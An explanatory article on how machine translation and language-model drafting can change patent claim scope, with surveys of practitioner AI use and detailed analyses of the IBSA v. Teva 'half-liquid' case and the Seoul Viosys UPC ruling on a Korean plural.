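# Risks and Safeguards for AI Assistance in Patent Translation and Prosecution

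## Patent texts, their translations and where AI is used

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. A national or regional patent office grants it, usually for up to twenty years from filing, and its exact wording determines what the right covers. An applicant who wants protection in several countries generally needs the text in several languages. Software now does much of this work. Machine translation uses either a dedicated system such as DeepL or a general language model such as those behind ChatGPT. Machine transcription turns speech or scanned pages into text. Language models also draft parts of applications and of letters to patent offices. Practitioners, the patent attorneys and agents entitled to act before the office, are accountable to it. Their exchange with the office, from filing to grant or refusal, is called prosecution.

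Translation errors can do more harm in patents than in many other documents. Su and Cheng (2026) point out in *PatTransBench*, a collection of test texts for patent translation, that one mistranslated hyphen or one missing "not" can change what a patent covers.

### Claims and description

Leaving aside the drawings and a short abstract, a patent has two parts. The description explains the invention, often over dozens of pages. The claims are the numbered sentences at the end, and each defines something that others may not do without permission. The range of products or processes that a claim covers is its claim scope. Here is an invented set:

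> 1. A drinking bottle comprising a lid and a filter attached to the lid, wherein the filter contains no silver and has pores no wider than 5 micrometres.
> 2. The bottle of claim 1, wherein the lid has a vent.
> 3. The bottle of claim 1, wherein the filter is made of clay.

A product infringes claim 1 if it has every feature the claim lists. A product that lacks one normally doesn't infringe, though courts in many countries extend claims slightly to cover close equivalents. "Comprising" means that extra parts make no difference, so a bottle with every listed feature and a handle still infringes. Claims 2 and 3 include everything in claim 1 and add a feature. The owner can fall back on these narrower claims if claim 1 turns out to be invalid.

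The test for validity compares the same checklist with older products and publications, known as prior art. If a single earlier bottle had every feature, the claim is not new and is therefore invalid.

If "attached" in claim 1 is changed to "glued", a competitor's bottle whose filter screws into the lid no longer infringes. But if a catalogue from 2009 shows a bottle with a screw-in filter and all the other features, the "attached" claim is invalid, while the "glued" claim is at least new. A translation that is too narrow therefore lets competitors avoid infringement, and one that is too broad may lose the patent.

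Judges and examiners read the claims in the light of the description, so a dictionary alone doesn't settle what "attached" means. If the description explains that the filter may be screwed or glued in, "attached" covers both. If it defines "attached" as permanently bonded, a bottle with a screw-in filter may fall outside the claim, even though the claim's wording is unchanged. The European Patent Office's highest board held in 2025, in decision G 1/24, that examiners must always consult the description and drawings when they interpret claims to assess patentability. An error in the description can therefore change what a claim covers. An error is critical if it changes what a claim covers or what an application discloses, but not if it only makes a sentence awkward.

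### From invention to lawsuit

Suppose the bottle's inventor is an engineer in Osaka. The engineer explains the bottle to a practitioner on a video call, and software *transcribes* the call. This account is the invention disclosure. The practitioner uses it to *draft* a description and claims in Japanese, perhaps with a language model's help, and files them at the Japan Patent Office. The Japanese application is the source text, the text in its original language.

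For twelve months after the first filing, the applicant may file for the same invention in other countries and claim the date of the first filing, called the priority date. Examiners then compare the later application only with what was public before that date. To count as the same invention, the later text has to match the earlier one in substance, and a bad translation can put that match in doubt.

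Filing also fixes the content of the application. The applicant may later cut, reword and narrow the text, but may not add anything that goes beyond the application as filed. European practitioners call such content added matter, and the US term is new matter. If the application as filed never discloses glue, no amendment can put "glued" into the claims. Language models make this mistake easy because they readily produce plausible extra details. Khomyakov (2026), in *AI Governance in Patent Attorney Practice*, warns of unsupported additions and omitted essential features, and calls for a strict check of every AI-suggested amendment against the original disclosure.

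Towards the end of the twelve months the applicant files a PCT application, a single international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. It lets the applicant seek national patents in many countries later, but does not lead to an international patent. Applicants filed about 275,900 PCT applications in 2025, according to the *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency that runs the system. WIPO publishes the application 18 months after the priority date, and before that its translators and contractors *translate* the abstract into English and French and the search report into English. Some of this work is post-editing, in which a human translator corrects a machine translation while comparing it with the source text. WIPO's *Audit Report of PCT Translation Division* (2025) reports that 3% of translations went through quality control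 in 2023 and 2024.

The applicant is responsible for translating the claims and the description. For most countries this happens around month 30, when the applicant enters the "national phase" at each chosen office and the whole application has to be translated. The office works from the version the applicant submits, called the filed translation. Applicants made 645,100 national phase entries in 2024, and machine translation is attractive because there is so much text and translating it is expensive. The Japan Patent Office's *イノベーション創出に資する外国語出願の受け入れ環境の在り方に関する調査研究について*, a survey published in March 2026 on how Japan should receive foreign-language applications, asked Japanese patent firms about cost. Of the 76 that answered, 36 said translating one foreign application into Japanese cost 200,000 to 500,000 yen, and 40 said translation made up more than 40% of the total cost.

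An applicant can also skip the PCT and file abroad directly in a foreign language. Japan then allows 16 months from the priority date for the translation, and the European Patent Office allows two months from filing.

Each patent office examines applications independently. Its examiners search older documents, many of them in *machine translation*. The Japan Patent Office, for example, stores Chinese, Korean and English patent documents in its search systems in machine-translated Japanese. When an examiner objects, the practitioner responds and *redrafts* the claims, so the national versions diverge. In *A Large-Scale Dataset for Cross-Lingual Multi-Jurisdiction Patent Drafting*, Le, Nonaka and colleagues (2026) linked Japanese and US claims from 884,179 groups of related applications. In a sample they examined more closely, 78.3% of the linked pairs differed in the number of claims, with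 a median gap of six, though some pairs compared one country's application with the other's granted patent, which widens the gap. In their example of a fuel cell, the first claim ended up requiring a particular glass bond and an embedded heater in Japan, but recessed plates with passages to distribute the flow in the United States. A mismatch between two language versions is therefore not in itself evidence of a translation error, because it may be deliberate.

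After grant, more *translation* can follow, depending on where the owner wants the patent to apply. Only some of these later translations have legal effect. If the owner sues the competitor over the bottle, the parties *translate* the patent, the correspondence with the patent office and the old catalogue for the court, and a person or program *transcribes* the hearing.

### How the software produces text

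Dedicated translation systems are neural networks trained on pairs of sentences, one a translation of the other. Patents supply such pairs in bulk, because the same application exists in several languages: Le and colleagues list one Japanese-English collection with about 350 million. The network encodes the source sentence as numbers and then writes the translation piece by piece, a piece being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the source x and the pieces already written. The probability of a whole translation y is the product of these steps:

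P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The system outputs a sequence for which this product is high. The formula does not include legal effect. Many systems also process only a sentence or a short passage at a time, which is one reason the same term can be translated differently on page 3 and page 30.

A general language model also writes piece by piece, but it was trained mostly to continue ordinary text, and then to follow instructions. It receives the source text and the translation request in one prompt. This lets a practitioner add a glossary or ask the model to keep the claim numbering, but it also means that the model may condense or tidy text it should only translate. Su and Cheng observed an odder failure in a model trained for patents. When asked for a translation into Uyghur, it translated the instruction instead of the source. An automatic check that tested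 only whether the output was non-empty passed all 38 languages in their test, although four of the outputs were useless.

Speech recognition cuts a recording into short slices and looks for the most probable words, based on both the sound and what people usually say. It can replace a rare chemical name with an everyday phrase that sounds similar, or turn "fifteen" into "fifty". Software that reads scanned pages similarly confuses characters that look alike, and can lose a minus sign or a subscript.

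All of these tools choose probable text even when they make mistakes, so their errors are often grammatical and easy to miss. The full version of the Japanese study, the Institute of Intellectual Property's *イノベーション創出に資する外国語出願の受け入れ環境の在り方に関する調査研究報告書* (2026), includes a small test of this. Researchers showed fifteen companies, patent firms and legal experts excerpts from English applications next to a human translation and two machine translations into Japanese. Thirteen gave DeepL at least 4 out of 5 for fluency, but only two gave it the top grade for key technical terms. One reviewer described passages that looked properly translated but, on close reading, meant something entirely different from the original.

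Most of the risk in patent translation probably comes from rare words. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports an expert review of three commercial models' translations of the ancient Greek medical writer Galen. Critical errors clustered around specialised terms that seldom or never occur in the surviving literature, and a reader without Greek could not see them. Galen's writing is very different from a patent, and modern Japanese or German offers far more training text than ancient Greek. Still, patents describe new things, and their authors coin terms for them.

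### The main types of error

The bottle claims can show each type.

| Error type | Source text | Translation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong term | "pores" | "holes" | A 4 mm screw hole in the filter now breaks the size limit |
| Inconsistent term | "filter" in claims 1 and 3 | "filter" in claim 1, "strainer" in claim 3 | Claim 3 seems to concern a different part |
| Omission | "attached to the lid" | nothing | The filter may sit anywhere, so more prior art fits |
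| Addition | "a filter" | "a replaceable filter" | Bottles with a permanent filter drop out |
| Lost negation | "contains no silver" | "contains silver" | The claim covers the opposite products |
| Wrong number or unit | "5 micrometres" | "5 millimetres" | Almost any sieve qualifies |
| Wrong singular or plural | "a filter" | "filters" | A bottle with one filter arguably escapes |
| Wrong reference between claims | claim 3: "the bottle of claim 1" | "the bottle of claim 2" | Claim 3 now requires a vent as well |

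Real machine translations contain the same problems. *TermJudge* (2026), a method for scoring terminology, gives the example of "repeaters", which means repeating earthquakes in its source text. The machine translation was "répétiteurs", an everyday French word, where a specialist would write "séismes répétitifs". In the Japanese interviews, DeepL translated "central body" in three different ways, so a reader of the Japanese could not tell whether the original had one part or three. It also left out the equivalent of "the" or "said", which shows that a part has already been mentioned in the claim, and added words that made a sentence easier to follow. The other system, TexTra, translated "claim" as a request for payment, though one reviewer suspected that its wording was more consistent than the human translator's.

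Omissions are the hardest translation errors to find. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators mark them only in the source, because the translation has no corresponding text to mark. Someone who proofreads only the translation will miss even a large omission, and one Japanese patent firm reported whole paragraphs missing. Singular and plural also cause trouble, because Japanese and Korean nouns usually don't show number. Whoever translates into English has to pick one, and the source may not make clear which is right.

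### How widely practitioners use these tools

Nearly everyone in the field has at least tried them. The Japan Patent Office survey, from late 2025, found that 75 of 80 patent firms and 94 of 114 Japanese companies and research bodies had used machine translation in patent work. (The question was about experience, so occasional use counts as a yes.)

*米国における AI の利用状況に関する調査報告書* (2026) reports a US survey of 84 people who work in intellectual property, run by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, between December 2025 and January 2026. Of these respondents, 87% could use AI in their work. That is close to the 83% of more than 700 lawyers who do use it in Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026). Among JETRO's respondents with access, 59% named translation as one of the three tasks for which they used AI most, and 49% named drafting. Nobody who drafted with AI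 had done so for more than three years. Most of those who could not use AI gave security and confidentiality as a reason.

Using AI to draft patent applications appears to be more recent than using it to translate. In an older survey by FICPI, an international federation of patent and trade mark attorneys, more than 63% of AI users used it for translation and about 19% for drafting patent applications. FICPI asked different people a different question from the later survey, so the size of the rise in drafting is uncertain.

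The Japanese survey also asked whether, for applications first written in English, an unedited machine translation would be acceptable as the text the patent office examines. Of the 80 patent firms, seven said yes and 57 said no.

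## IBSA v. Teva: a word choice that invalidated a patent

Tirosint is a soft capsule of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The Swiss drug company IBSA owned US patent 7,723,390 on it, which claimed priority to an Italian application from July 2001. The Italian text used the word *semiliquido* for one kind of capsule filling. Most translators would write "semi-liquid". The US application used "half-liquid" instead, and the US patent office granted claims containing that word.

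When Teva applied to sell a generic version, IBSA sued for infringement of six claims. Teva argued that nobody could tell what a "half-liquid" is. Judge Andrews (2019) of the federal trial court in Delaware agreed with Teva in *IBSA Institut Biochimique, S.A. et al v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc*. IBSA appealed to the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, and lost again on 31 July 2020. Chief Judge Prost's (2020) opinion in *IBSA Institut Biochimique, S.A. v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc* held all six claims invalid.

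Claim 1 covered the hormone as either a soft capsule with "a liquid or half-liquid inner phase" or a uniform gel that the patient swallows whole. The disputed word appeared only in the capsule option, but a claim is valid or invalid as a whole, so IBSA lost its coverage of the gel too. The other five claims were also invalid because they all depended on claim 1.

### The test for indefiniteness

A US claim is invalid if it is indefinite, which roughly means that its limits are too unclear. The Supreme Court set the current test in *Nautilus v. Biosig* (2014). A judge reads the claim together with the description and the prosecution record, and asks whether someone skilled in the field would know "with reasonable certainty" what it covers. Competitors must be able to tell what they are still free to do, but the claim needn't be perfectly precise, since language doesn't allow that. In the bottle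 claims, anyone with a good microscope can check for "pores no wider than 5 micrometres", but "fairly small pores" would probably be indefinite if the description gave no guidance.

Judges consider the claims, the description and the prosecution record before outside evidence such as dictionaries and experts, which carries less weight. A challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to invalidate a claim. Teva also challenged the word "hardness" in claim 8, but lost because it relied on common sense and offered no expert testimony.

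### How the judges looked for a meaning

IBSA argued that "half-liquid" meant semi-liquid, "having a thick consistency between solid and liquid". Teva's fallback, if the court insisted on a definition, was that a half-liquid is not a solid, paste, gel, slurry or gas.

The claim itself was little help. It shows that a half-liquid differs from a liquid, and Prost found nothing more in it.

The description further weakened IBSA's case. One passage lists the possible fillings as "a liquid, a half-liquid, a paste, a gel, an emulsion or a suspension". Prost read the "or" as marking alternatives, so a half-liquid had to be something other than a paste or a gel. IBSA's definition would have included both, because they are thick and have a consistency between solid and liquid. IBSA pointed to another passage, about a paste or gel in "a liquid or half liquid vehicle". The court replied that the vehicle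 is an ingredient of the filling and need not have the same consistency as the whole.

The patent's description also cites *Remington's Pharmaceutical Sciences*, a standard textbook that uses the term "semi-liquid", to explain how to make the capsules. IBSA argued that this suggested "half-liquid" and "semi-liquid" were synonyms. Andrews concluded instead that the applicant knew the established term and chose not to use it. Prost gave the citation little weight because a passage about capsule machines doesn't help anyone find the boundary of a half-liquid.

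The prosecution record included claim 24, which the applicant had proposed in April 2005 and withdrawn in 2006. It used the phrase "liquid or semi-liquid vehicle", but it depended on claim 20, which used "half-liquid" and later became claim 1 of the patent. US courts presume that different words in a set of claims have different meanings. Although claim 24 never became part of the patent, both courts treated it as evidence that the applicant knew both words and meant different things by them. The applicant had also told the examiner that the invention was not a certain kind of gel and not a "high concentration slurry". Andrews concluded that these statements excluded some substances that might otherwise count as half-liquids, but that they did not make clear which ones.

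Only the outside evidence remained. IBSA found no scientific dictionary that included "half-liquid". It found an 1896 Webster's that defined "semiliquid" as "half liquid; semifluid", but Andrews gave almost no weight to a century-old entry for a different word. Four older patents used "half-liquid", but only in phrases such as "half-liquid bases".

In a deposition, Teva's lawyers asked IBSA's expert, Dr Chyall, how someone could determine that a capsule filling was *not* a half-liquid. Chyall wasn't sure, and couldn't tell whether IBSA's definition would exclude the gel and the slurry that the applicant had distinguished. Teva's expert had submitted only a very short declaration that the term had no meaning in the field, but Andrews accepted it "almost by default".

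### Why the Italian text did not help

The US file included the Italian application, which used *semiliquido* wherever the patent had "half-liquid". In February 2019, during the lawsuit, IBSA obtained a certified translation that rendered the word as "semi-liquid". IBSA argued that "half-liquid" therefore meant "semi-liquid", since both were translations of *semiliquido*.

Judge Andrews compared the certified translation with the patent and noticed that they differed in many other places as well. He reasoned that translation takes judgment, and that the applicant had used that judgment when putting the invention into English for the US patent office. The applicant's English wording was therefore better evidence than a "litigation-inspired translation done in 2019". He gave the Italian text no weight, and added in a footnote that the skilled reader of a US patent doesn't have to know Italian.

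Prost wrote that a court may consider a foreign application, but where it differs from the US text, the court may treat the difference as intentional. The US text differed in substance from the Italian application, which lacked both the swallowable gel in claim 1 and the word "gel" in the list of fillings. A skilled reader would therefore probably take the change from *semiliquido* to "half-liquid" as deliberate too, and understand the new term to have a different scope. As precedent, the opinion cites *Abbott v. Sandoz* (2009), in which a Japanese application covered two crystal forms of a drug and the US patent left one out.

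That precedent seems weak support because it involved dropping a crystal form, which doesn't happen by choosing a synonym, whereas a translator might well write "half-liquid" for *semiliquido*.

### Was the difference deliberate?

IBSA's best reply came a month later in *Petition for Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc on Behalf of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (Oelke, Johnson and colleagues, 2020), which went through the differences that had impressed the judges. The certified translation has "pharmaceutical formulations" and "fatigue" where the patent has "pharmaceutical compositions" and "tiredness". These differences show that two translators worked from similar Italian, and hardly that the inventors changed their minds. "Half-liquid" also occurs as often as *semiliquido*, in the same places. On the court's theory, the inventors coined a new term, substituted it for the old one throughout, and never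 explained it.

Oelke and colleagues also had a good answer on claim 24. A new claim needs support in the application as filed, and "semi-liquid" appeared nowhere in the US description, so the claim could only have had support if "semi-liquid" meant "half-liquid".

Claim 24 also supports an argument that appears in neither the opinions nor the petition. Claim 20 required the capsule to have a liquid or half-liquid filling. Claim 24 depended on claim 20, so it included that requirement, and it specified a paste or gel. On the natural reading, then, a paste or gel could be a half-liquid filling, which is the opposite of what the judges inferred from the list in the description.

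The European version of the application suggests even more strongly that the word was a slip. The applicant filed it in English in July 2002, and the European Patent Office published it as EP 1 291 021 A2. Its description has a capsule filled with a paste or gel in "a liquid or half liquid vehicle" of ethanol, glycerin or both, but its claim 14 calls the vehicle in the same filling "liquid or semi-liquid". Claim 14 also matches the US claim 24 almost word for word, so the 2005 claim looks as if someone copied it from the older text without fixing the inconsistency. Neither court mentions the European version, and neither does IBSA's petition.

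There are other traces of a hurried translation. The European text has the Italian "o" in two places where it should have "or". The Canadian version, *Pharmaceutical Formulations for Thyroid Hormones* (Garavani, Marchiorri and colleagues, 2003), warns that heart patients risk "angina, myocardial infarct or ictus"; *ictus* is the everyday Italian word for a stroke.

So the courts were probably wrong about what happened in 2002, but it's less clear that they were wrong about the law. The test is what a skilled reader would understand from the US patent and its record, and that reader can't know how the translator worked. The applicant also added the gel to the text while translating it, and someone who sees only the result can't easily tell such revisions from translation choices.

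Proving the slip might not have been enough either, because the certified translation also lists "a semi-liquid, a paste" as separate fillings, and IBSA would still have had to explain the boundary between them. Oelke and colleagues replied that "semi-liquid" is a well-known term that people in the field use without trouble, and that the law doesn't require mathematical precision. They pointed out that in *Sonix v. Publications International* (2017), the same court had accepted the term "visually negligible" because the patent gave examples and explained what affected visibility. IBSA would have had a much better chance with "semi-liquid" in claim 1, but it could still have lost.

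### How a synonym became a different word

"Half-liquid" had two problems, and IBSA might have survived either one alone.

If the record had contained nothing but the odd word, a judge might well have read it as a clumsy way of saying semi-liquid. Clumsy wording doesn't by itself invalidate a patent. In the same case, Teva argued that "thyroid hormones", being plural, required at least two different hormones. Andrews rejected this, comparing the phrase to a road sign that warns of rattlesnakes, which also warns of a single snake. The context made the meaning plain, since the description repeatedly referred to "T3 and/or T4", the two hormones in question, and 31 of its 36 examples contained only one of them.

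Switching between two ordinary words, such as "filter" and "strainer", can also do harm, but a court can still rely on each word's usual meaning.

The combination is worse because, once "semi-liquid" appears alongside "half-liquid", the presumption that different words have different meanings rules out the one sensible reading of "half-liquid". Hardly anyone else uses the word, so there is no other meaning to fall back on. Every appearance of "semi-liquid", the correct term, in the textbook or in claim 24 became evidence that the applicant had meant something else by "half-liquid".

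Patent examiners can't be relied on to catch this. The US examiner allowed claim 1 in 2010. Canada granted a patent with the same claim 1 in 2012 (Garavani et al., Canadian patent record), and it ran to the end of its term. An owner who notices a mistranslation can sometimes correct it, as in *In re Oda*, but this lawsuit was about what the printed word meant.

### Whether translation software would repeat it

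Nothing in the court papers suggests that software translated the Italian application. Software today would probably not make the same mistake with this word, because it tends to produce probable text and "semi-liquid" is the common equivalent of *semiliquido*. That tendency is risky with newly coined terms. An odd literal translation like "half-liquid" is more likely when a compound is too new or too rare to have an established translation, and the system has to build one from the parts.

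Inconsistency, as in DeepL's three versions of "central body", is the more likely failure. A general language model can avoid it more easily if the whole application is in its prompt. It may still vary its terms, especially if asked for fluent English, because good prose ordinarily avoids repetition. Readers can consult tests such as PatentAgentBench to see how consistently current models use a term.

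Some of the risk comes from how people use the software. Prosecution takes years, and claim 24 came almost three years after the European text. A practitioner who translates the description with one system and an amendment with its successor may end up with inconsistent terms. If the description uses "half-liquid" throughout and a practitioner asks a language model to draft another dependent claim, the model may well write "semi-liquid", because that is the normal word. The new claim would be in better English than the rest of the patent, but it would create the same contrast that hurt IBSA. A human post-editor who corrects the term in the claims but overlooks the description would create the same problem.

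A fixed glossary prevents the contrast, since the software then has to use one English word for each Italian one. It doesn't prevent a bad choice, because if the glossary contained "half-liquid", the odd word would appear everywhere. Translating the English back into Italian probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, because "half-liquid" goes back to *semiliquido*, which matches the original. A search of the technical literature would have been more useful, since IBSA's own expert knew of no textbook or peer-reviewed journal that used the term.

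## Seoul Viosys v. expert: a Korean plural and the burden of proof

IBSA tried to rescue its patent with a translation made during the lawsuit, but failed because the US courts gave its Italian application little or no weight. The Korean LED maker Seoul Viosys tried the same approach in Europe and failed for a different reason. Its Korean application was the legally authoritative text, but Viosys couldn't prove that its own first English translation of it was wrong.

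Seoul Viosys sued two companies in the German retail group Expert for selling the Emporia SMART.5, a phone with an LED chip in its camera module. It brought the case at the Unified Patent Court (UPC), which hears patent cases for most EU countries, and relied on two patents from the same family. On 10 October 2024 the court's Düsseldorf division held that the phone infringed EP 3 926 698 and banned its sale in seven countries, but it declared EP 3 223 320 invalid. Viosys then lost both cases on appeal. Expert may sell the phones again, Richter (2025) reported for the legal news site JUVE Patent.

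The UPC Court of Appeal dealt with the translation in its 5 November ruling on EP 3 223 320, *Entscheidung des Berufungsgerichts des Einheitlichen Patentgerichts* (2025).

### The LED and its mesas

An LED of this type is a stack of thin layers on a base, the substrate. The light comes from an active layer between two semiconductor layers. To make electrical contact with the lower semiconductor layer, the manufacturer must etch away parts of the layers above it. The raised area that remains is called a mesa. One contact is a reflective electrode on top of the mesa, and the other touches the lower layer where etching has exposed it.

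Current therefore has to travel sideways through the lower layer from one contact to the other. Parts of the mesa far from a contact get less current, so the LED shines unevenly, wastes energy and overheats in spots. The invention adds a "current spreading layer" to distribute the current more evenly.

The manufacturer can etch long trenches or round holes. Trenches leave separate strips, which are clearly several mesas. Holes may leave the raised area connected, like a sheet of metal with holes drilled in it, so it's less clear whether there are several mesas.

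Claim 1 requires "a mesa". The Düsseldorf judges took this to mean exactly one. The appeal judges agreed with Viosys that it means at least one, partly because "comprising" allows for extra parts. But this did not help Viosys, because the claim covers an LED with a single mesa on either reading. If the original application disclosed only LEDs with several mesas, the claim covered more than the application disclosed. Viosys's fallback versions of the claim all concerned single-mesa LEDs too, which suggests that the chip in the phone had only one. The appeal judges decided the case without comparing the phone with the claim.

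### The test for added matter

EP 3 223 320 came from a divisional application, which an applicant splits off from an earlier application. A divisional keeps the earlier filing date but may not go beyond the earlier text. The earlier application here was a Korean PCT application, which Viosys had taken into the European phase with an English translation.

To decide whether matter has been added, the court asks what a skilled reader would have derived "directly and unambiguously" from the whole application on its filing date, using general knowledge of the field. Implied content counts only if it follows clearly and unambiguously from the explicit content. A claim in a divisional application must pass this test against every earlier application in the chain.

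The test is strict. Viosys pointed out that one could build an LED with etched holes, one electrode and one mesa. The judges considered this irrelevant because the application had not disclosed such an LED. They treated an argument about cutting the same way. The application describes how the manufacturer divides the substrate into individual chips, and Viosys said that the cuts run between the mesas, leaving one mesa on each chip. But the application doesn't describe where the cuts run, and its next paragraphs describe a single diode with several mesas.

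The European Patent Office applies much the same test. In the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1570/10* (2013), the lift maker Kone claimed hoisting ropes made of steel wires with a strength above 2000 N/mm². The application gave that figure in three places, each time with a wire thickness. Kone argued that a skilled reader would see strength and thickness as independent. The board disagreed and held that claiming the strength without a thickness was added matter.

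The Viosys companion case shows that the same reasoning can apply to a claim that doesn't contain the disputed word. Claim 1 of EP 3 926 698 mentions only "mesa-etched areas", and the Düsseldorf judges had concluded that the number of mesas was irrelevant. The UPC Court of Appeal's *Entscheidung des Berufungsgerichts des Einheitlichen Patentgerichts* (2025) of 2 October reversed that finding. Etching produces mesas, so the claim covered LEDs with one mesa as well as several. The original application had also attributed the better spread of current to the new layer covering "the plurality of mesas", so the number was part of the invention.

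The second ground in that case was the claim's requirement that the openings be near the edge of the substrate. The judges understood this to mean that no part of a mesa lies between the outermost opening and the edge, and the design with holes doesn't meet that requirement. In Düsseldorf, Viosys had made the same point about an older US publication with a similar hole pattern, to distinguish its own invention, but it changed its position on appeal. Osborne Clarke's *expert e-commerce & Anor v Seoul Viosys*, a law firm's summary, notes that this ground would hold even if the drawings did show a single mesa. Claim 1 of EP 3 223 320 has a similar edge requirement, which the judges left open, so Viosys might have lost that patent even with a perfect translation.

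### Two electrodes, or two parts of one

Viosys accepted that most of the drawings show several mesas. It relied on Figures 24 to 26, which show the hole pattern, and argued that they contain one continuous plateau.

The text about these figures never uses the word "mesa", so the judges counted electrodes instead. Both sides had agreed at the hearing that an LED always has one electrode per mesa. The filed translation mentions two exposed reflective electrodes in the cross-section of Figure 24, and electrodes that an insulating layer covers completely. The judges took the cross-section to show two exposed electrodes and one covered one, and therefore three mesas.

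On appeal, Viosys produced the Korean text for the first time, with a new English translation. The Korean text has the numeral 2 next to "reflective electrode" without any plural marking. Viosys conceded that English has no grammatical equivalent and proposed "two parts of the reflective electrode" as the closest to the intended meaning. On that reading, there would be only one electrode, and therefore only one mesa.

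The judges saw no reason to think the numeral was wrong. A skilled reader would keep the 2 and understand the noun as plural. A few lines earlier, the Korean has the same noun without a numeral, where the filed translation has "the reflective electrodes 140 are exposed". The judges accepted that the Korean looks singular there, but thought it could just as well refer to separate electrodes, some exposed and some covered, and that the cross-section supported this.

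Their best argument came from Viosys's own new translation, which used the same phrase, "two parts of the reflective electrode", for another drawing three pages earlier. Nobody disputed that this drawing shows three mesas and three electrodes, so the phrase can't be a sign that there is only one electrode.

Viosys also called an LED with three mesas in this arrangement "technically absurd". The judges accepted that such an LED might perform less well, but Viosys had offered no evidence for any stronger claim.

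The ruling describes the Korean wording as inconsistent, which is probably a misunderstanding. The Korean plural ending is optional, and writers normally leave it off after a numeral. English does something similar in "two sheep". If the Korean joins a 2 to a bare noun, as the ruling describes, then "two reflective electrodes" is the ordinary translation and there was no error to correct. Only the nouns without a numeral are ambiguous between singular and plural.

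The comparison of the drawings is less convincing. A metal sheet cut along a row of holes shows separate pieces on the cut face, just as several separate strips would, so a cross-section with three raised parts is weak evidence of three mesas. The rule of one electrode per mesa is also consistent with a single mesa, because if the plateau is one piece, perhaps the electrode is too.

But Viosys needed more than a plausible reading. The judges added that even if a skilled reader had doubts, there would still be no clear and unambiguous disclosure of a single mesa. This standard is difficult for owners of patents first written in Korean or Japanese. If the original doesn't specify singular or plural, the most faithful translation doesn't either, and the text doesn't support a claim that depends on the singular.

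### Who has to prove the error

Under the European Patent Convention, a patent is invalid if it goes beyond the application "as originally filed", which in this case was the Korean text. The UPC Court of Appeal nevertheless held that a court should determine the content of that application primarily from a translation. Viosys had argued that filing a translation is a formality. The court answered that the European Patent Office examines the application on the basis of the translation and checks later amendments against it. The applicant also has an interest in the office examining the true content, so courts and competitors can presume that the filed translation is accurate.

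The patent owner can rebut the presumption but bears the burden of doing so. Expert had shown that the claim went beyond the filed English text. Viosys then had to prove both that this text was wrong and that the claim stayed within a correct translation. Submitting a second translation and asserting that it was correct was not enough. Expert disputed it, and the judges would have expected a specialist's opinion on the peculiarities of Korean. If the point about numerals is right, an honest specialist's opinion would have hurt Viosys's case. The judges also noted that Viosys had used only the filed English translation in its written arguments in Düsseldorf.

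None of this departed much from practice. In the lift-rope case, the EPO Boards of Appeal called the English publication the application as originally filed, because it corresponded to the translation of the Finnish original.

### Whether the rule is fair

It can seem harsh that a translator's mistake with a plural may lose a Korean company protection for something its engineers did describe. The company may have nobody who can check patent English, so it pays a translator and trusts the result.

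The court's reasoning also has a gap, because an applicant's interest in an accurate translation doesn't help the applicant recognise one. The gap is wider if the applicant files an unedited machine translation. Perhaps nobody has compared it with the original, so there is very little basis for presuming that it is accurate.

Still, the rule seems right, because somebody has to bear the risk of a bad translation, and the patent owner is much better placed to do so than a phone retailer. The owner picks the translator or the software, can ask the inventors what they meant, and can have the text checked at any time before suing. Procedures exist for correcting a filed translation, and the ruling mentions no attempt by Viosys to use one. The retailer has only the published English text. If an owner could replace that text simply by submitting a new version, competitors could never rely on it,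 and owners would be tempted to order whatever translation the lawsuit required. Viosys submitted its new version after losing in the first instance.

This argument is stronger when the applicant uses a machine. An applicant who skips human checking saves money, and it would be odd if competitors then had to pay for the mistakes. The burden is also not very heavy, since a linguist's opinion costs a small fraction of the €500,000 at which the Düsseldorf judges had valued each of the two actions over this patent. It would be heavier for a small company with dozens of machine errors in one application, which might have to prove them one by one.

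The presumption is more troubling when the error favours the patent owner. Suppose the Korean had clearly described several electrodes and the filed English only one. The ruling doesn't address this, but by its logic Expert presumably couldn't have relied on the Korean without proving the mistake. Competitors who can't read Korean would find it hard even to suspect a mistake.

### The ruling in machine translation

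The judges wrote in German. An English version on the Véron law firm's website, the UPC Court of Appeal's *Decision of the Appeal Court of the Unified Patent Court* (2025), carries a DeepL label on every page. It reads smoothly and gets most of the argument across. Compared with the German, it also has errors like these:

| German original | DeepL | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "auf der Mesa angeordnet" | "ordered on the mesa" | arranged on the mesa (the claim has "disposed on") |
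| "mesageätzten" | "message-etched" | mesa-etched |
| "umfassend" | "comprehensive" | comprising |
| "liegt … frei" | "extends through" | is exposed |
| "das GEI" | "the EPO" | the court of first instance |
| "mit einer Mesa" | "with a mesa" | with one mesa |
| "2 reflektierende Elektrode" | "2 reflective electrodes" | 2 reflective electrode (singular) |

The first two errors are harmless because any reader can see that something is wrong. "Comprehensive" is worse because "comprising" is one of the most important words in patent law, and the judges relied on it to hold that "a mesa" means at least one.

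"Extends through" would be a critical error in a filed translation. The claim requires a semiconductor layer to be exposed through the insulating layer, which means the insulation has a gap above the semiconductor. In DeepL's version, the semiconductor passes through the insulation. German splits the verb and puts "frei" at the end of the phrase, which may be why the software missed it.

With "the EPO", a reader would think that the European Patent Office had found the patent invalid, when in fact it had granted it.

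German uses the same word, "eine", for "a" and "one", and DeepL chose wrongly in both directions. In its translation, the Düsseldorf judges find that the earlier application "did not disclose an embodiment with a mesa", although every version of the LED has at least one. Elsewhere it translates the claim's wording as "one mesa", although the claim is in English and uses "a mesa".

The last row of the table is the most telling. According to the German sentence, a skilled reader would understand the singular "2 reflektierende Elektrode" as the plural "2 reflektierende Elektroden". DeepL translated both phrases as "2 reflective electrodes", replacing the deliberately ungrammatical singular with normal English. Someone who reads only this version can't tell what the parties were arguing about.

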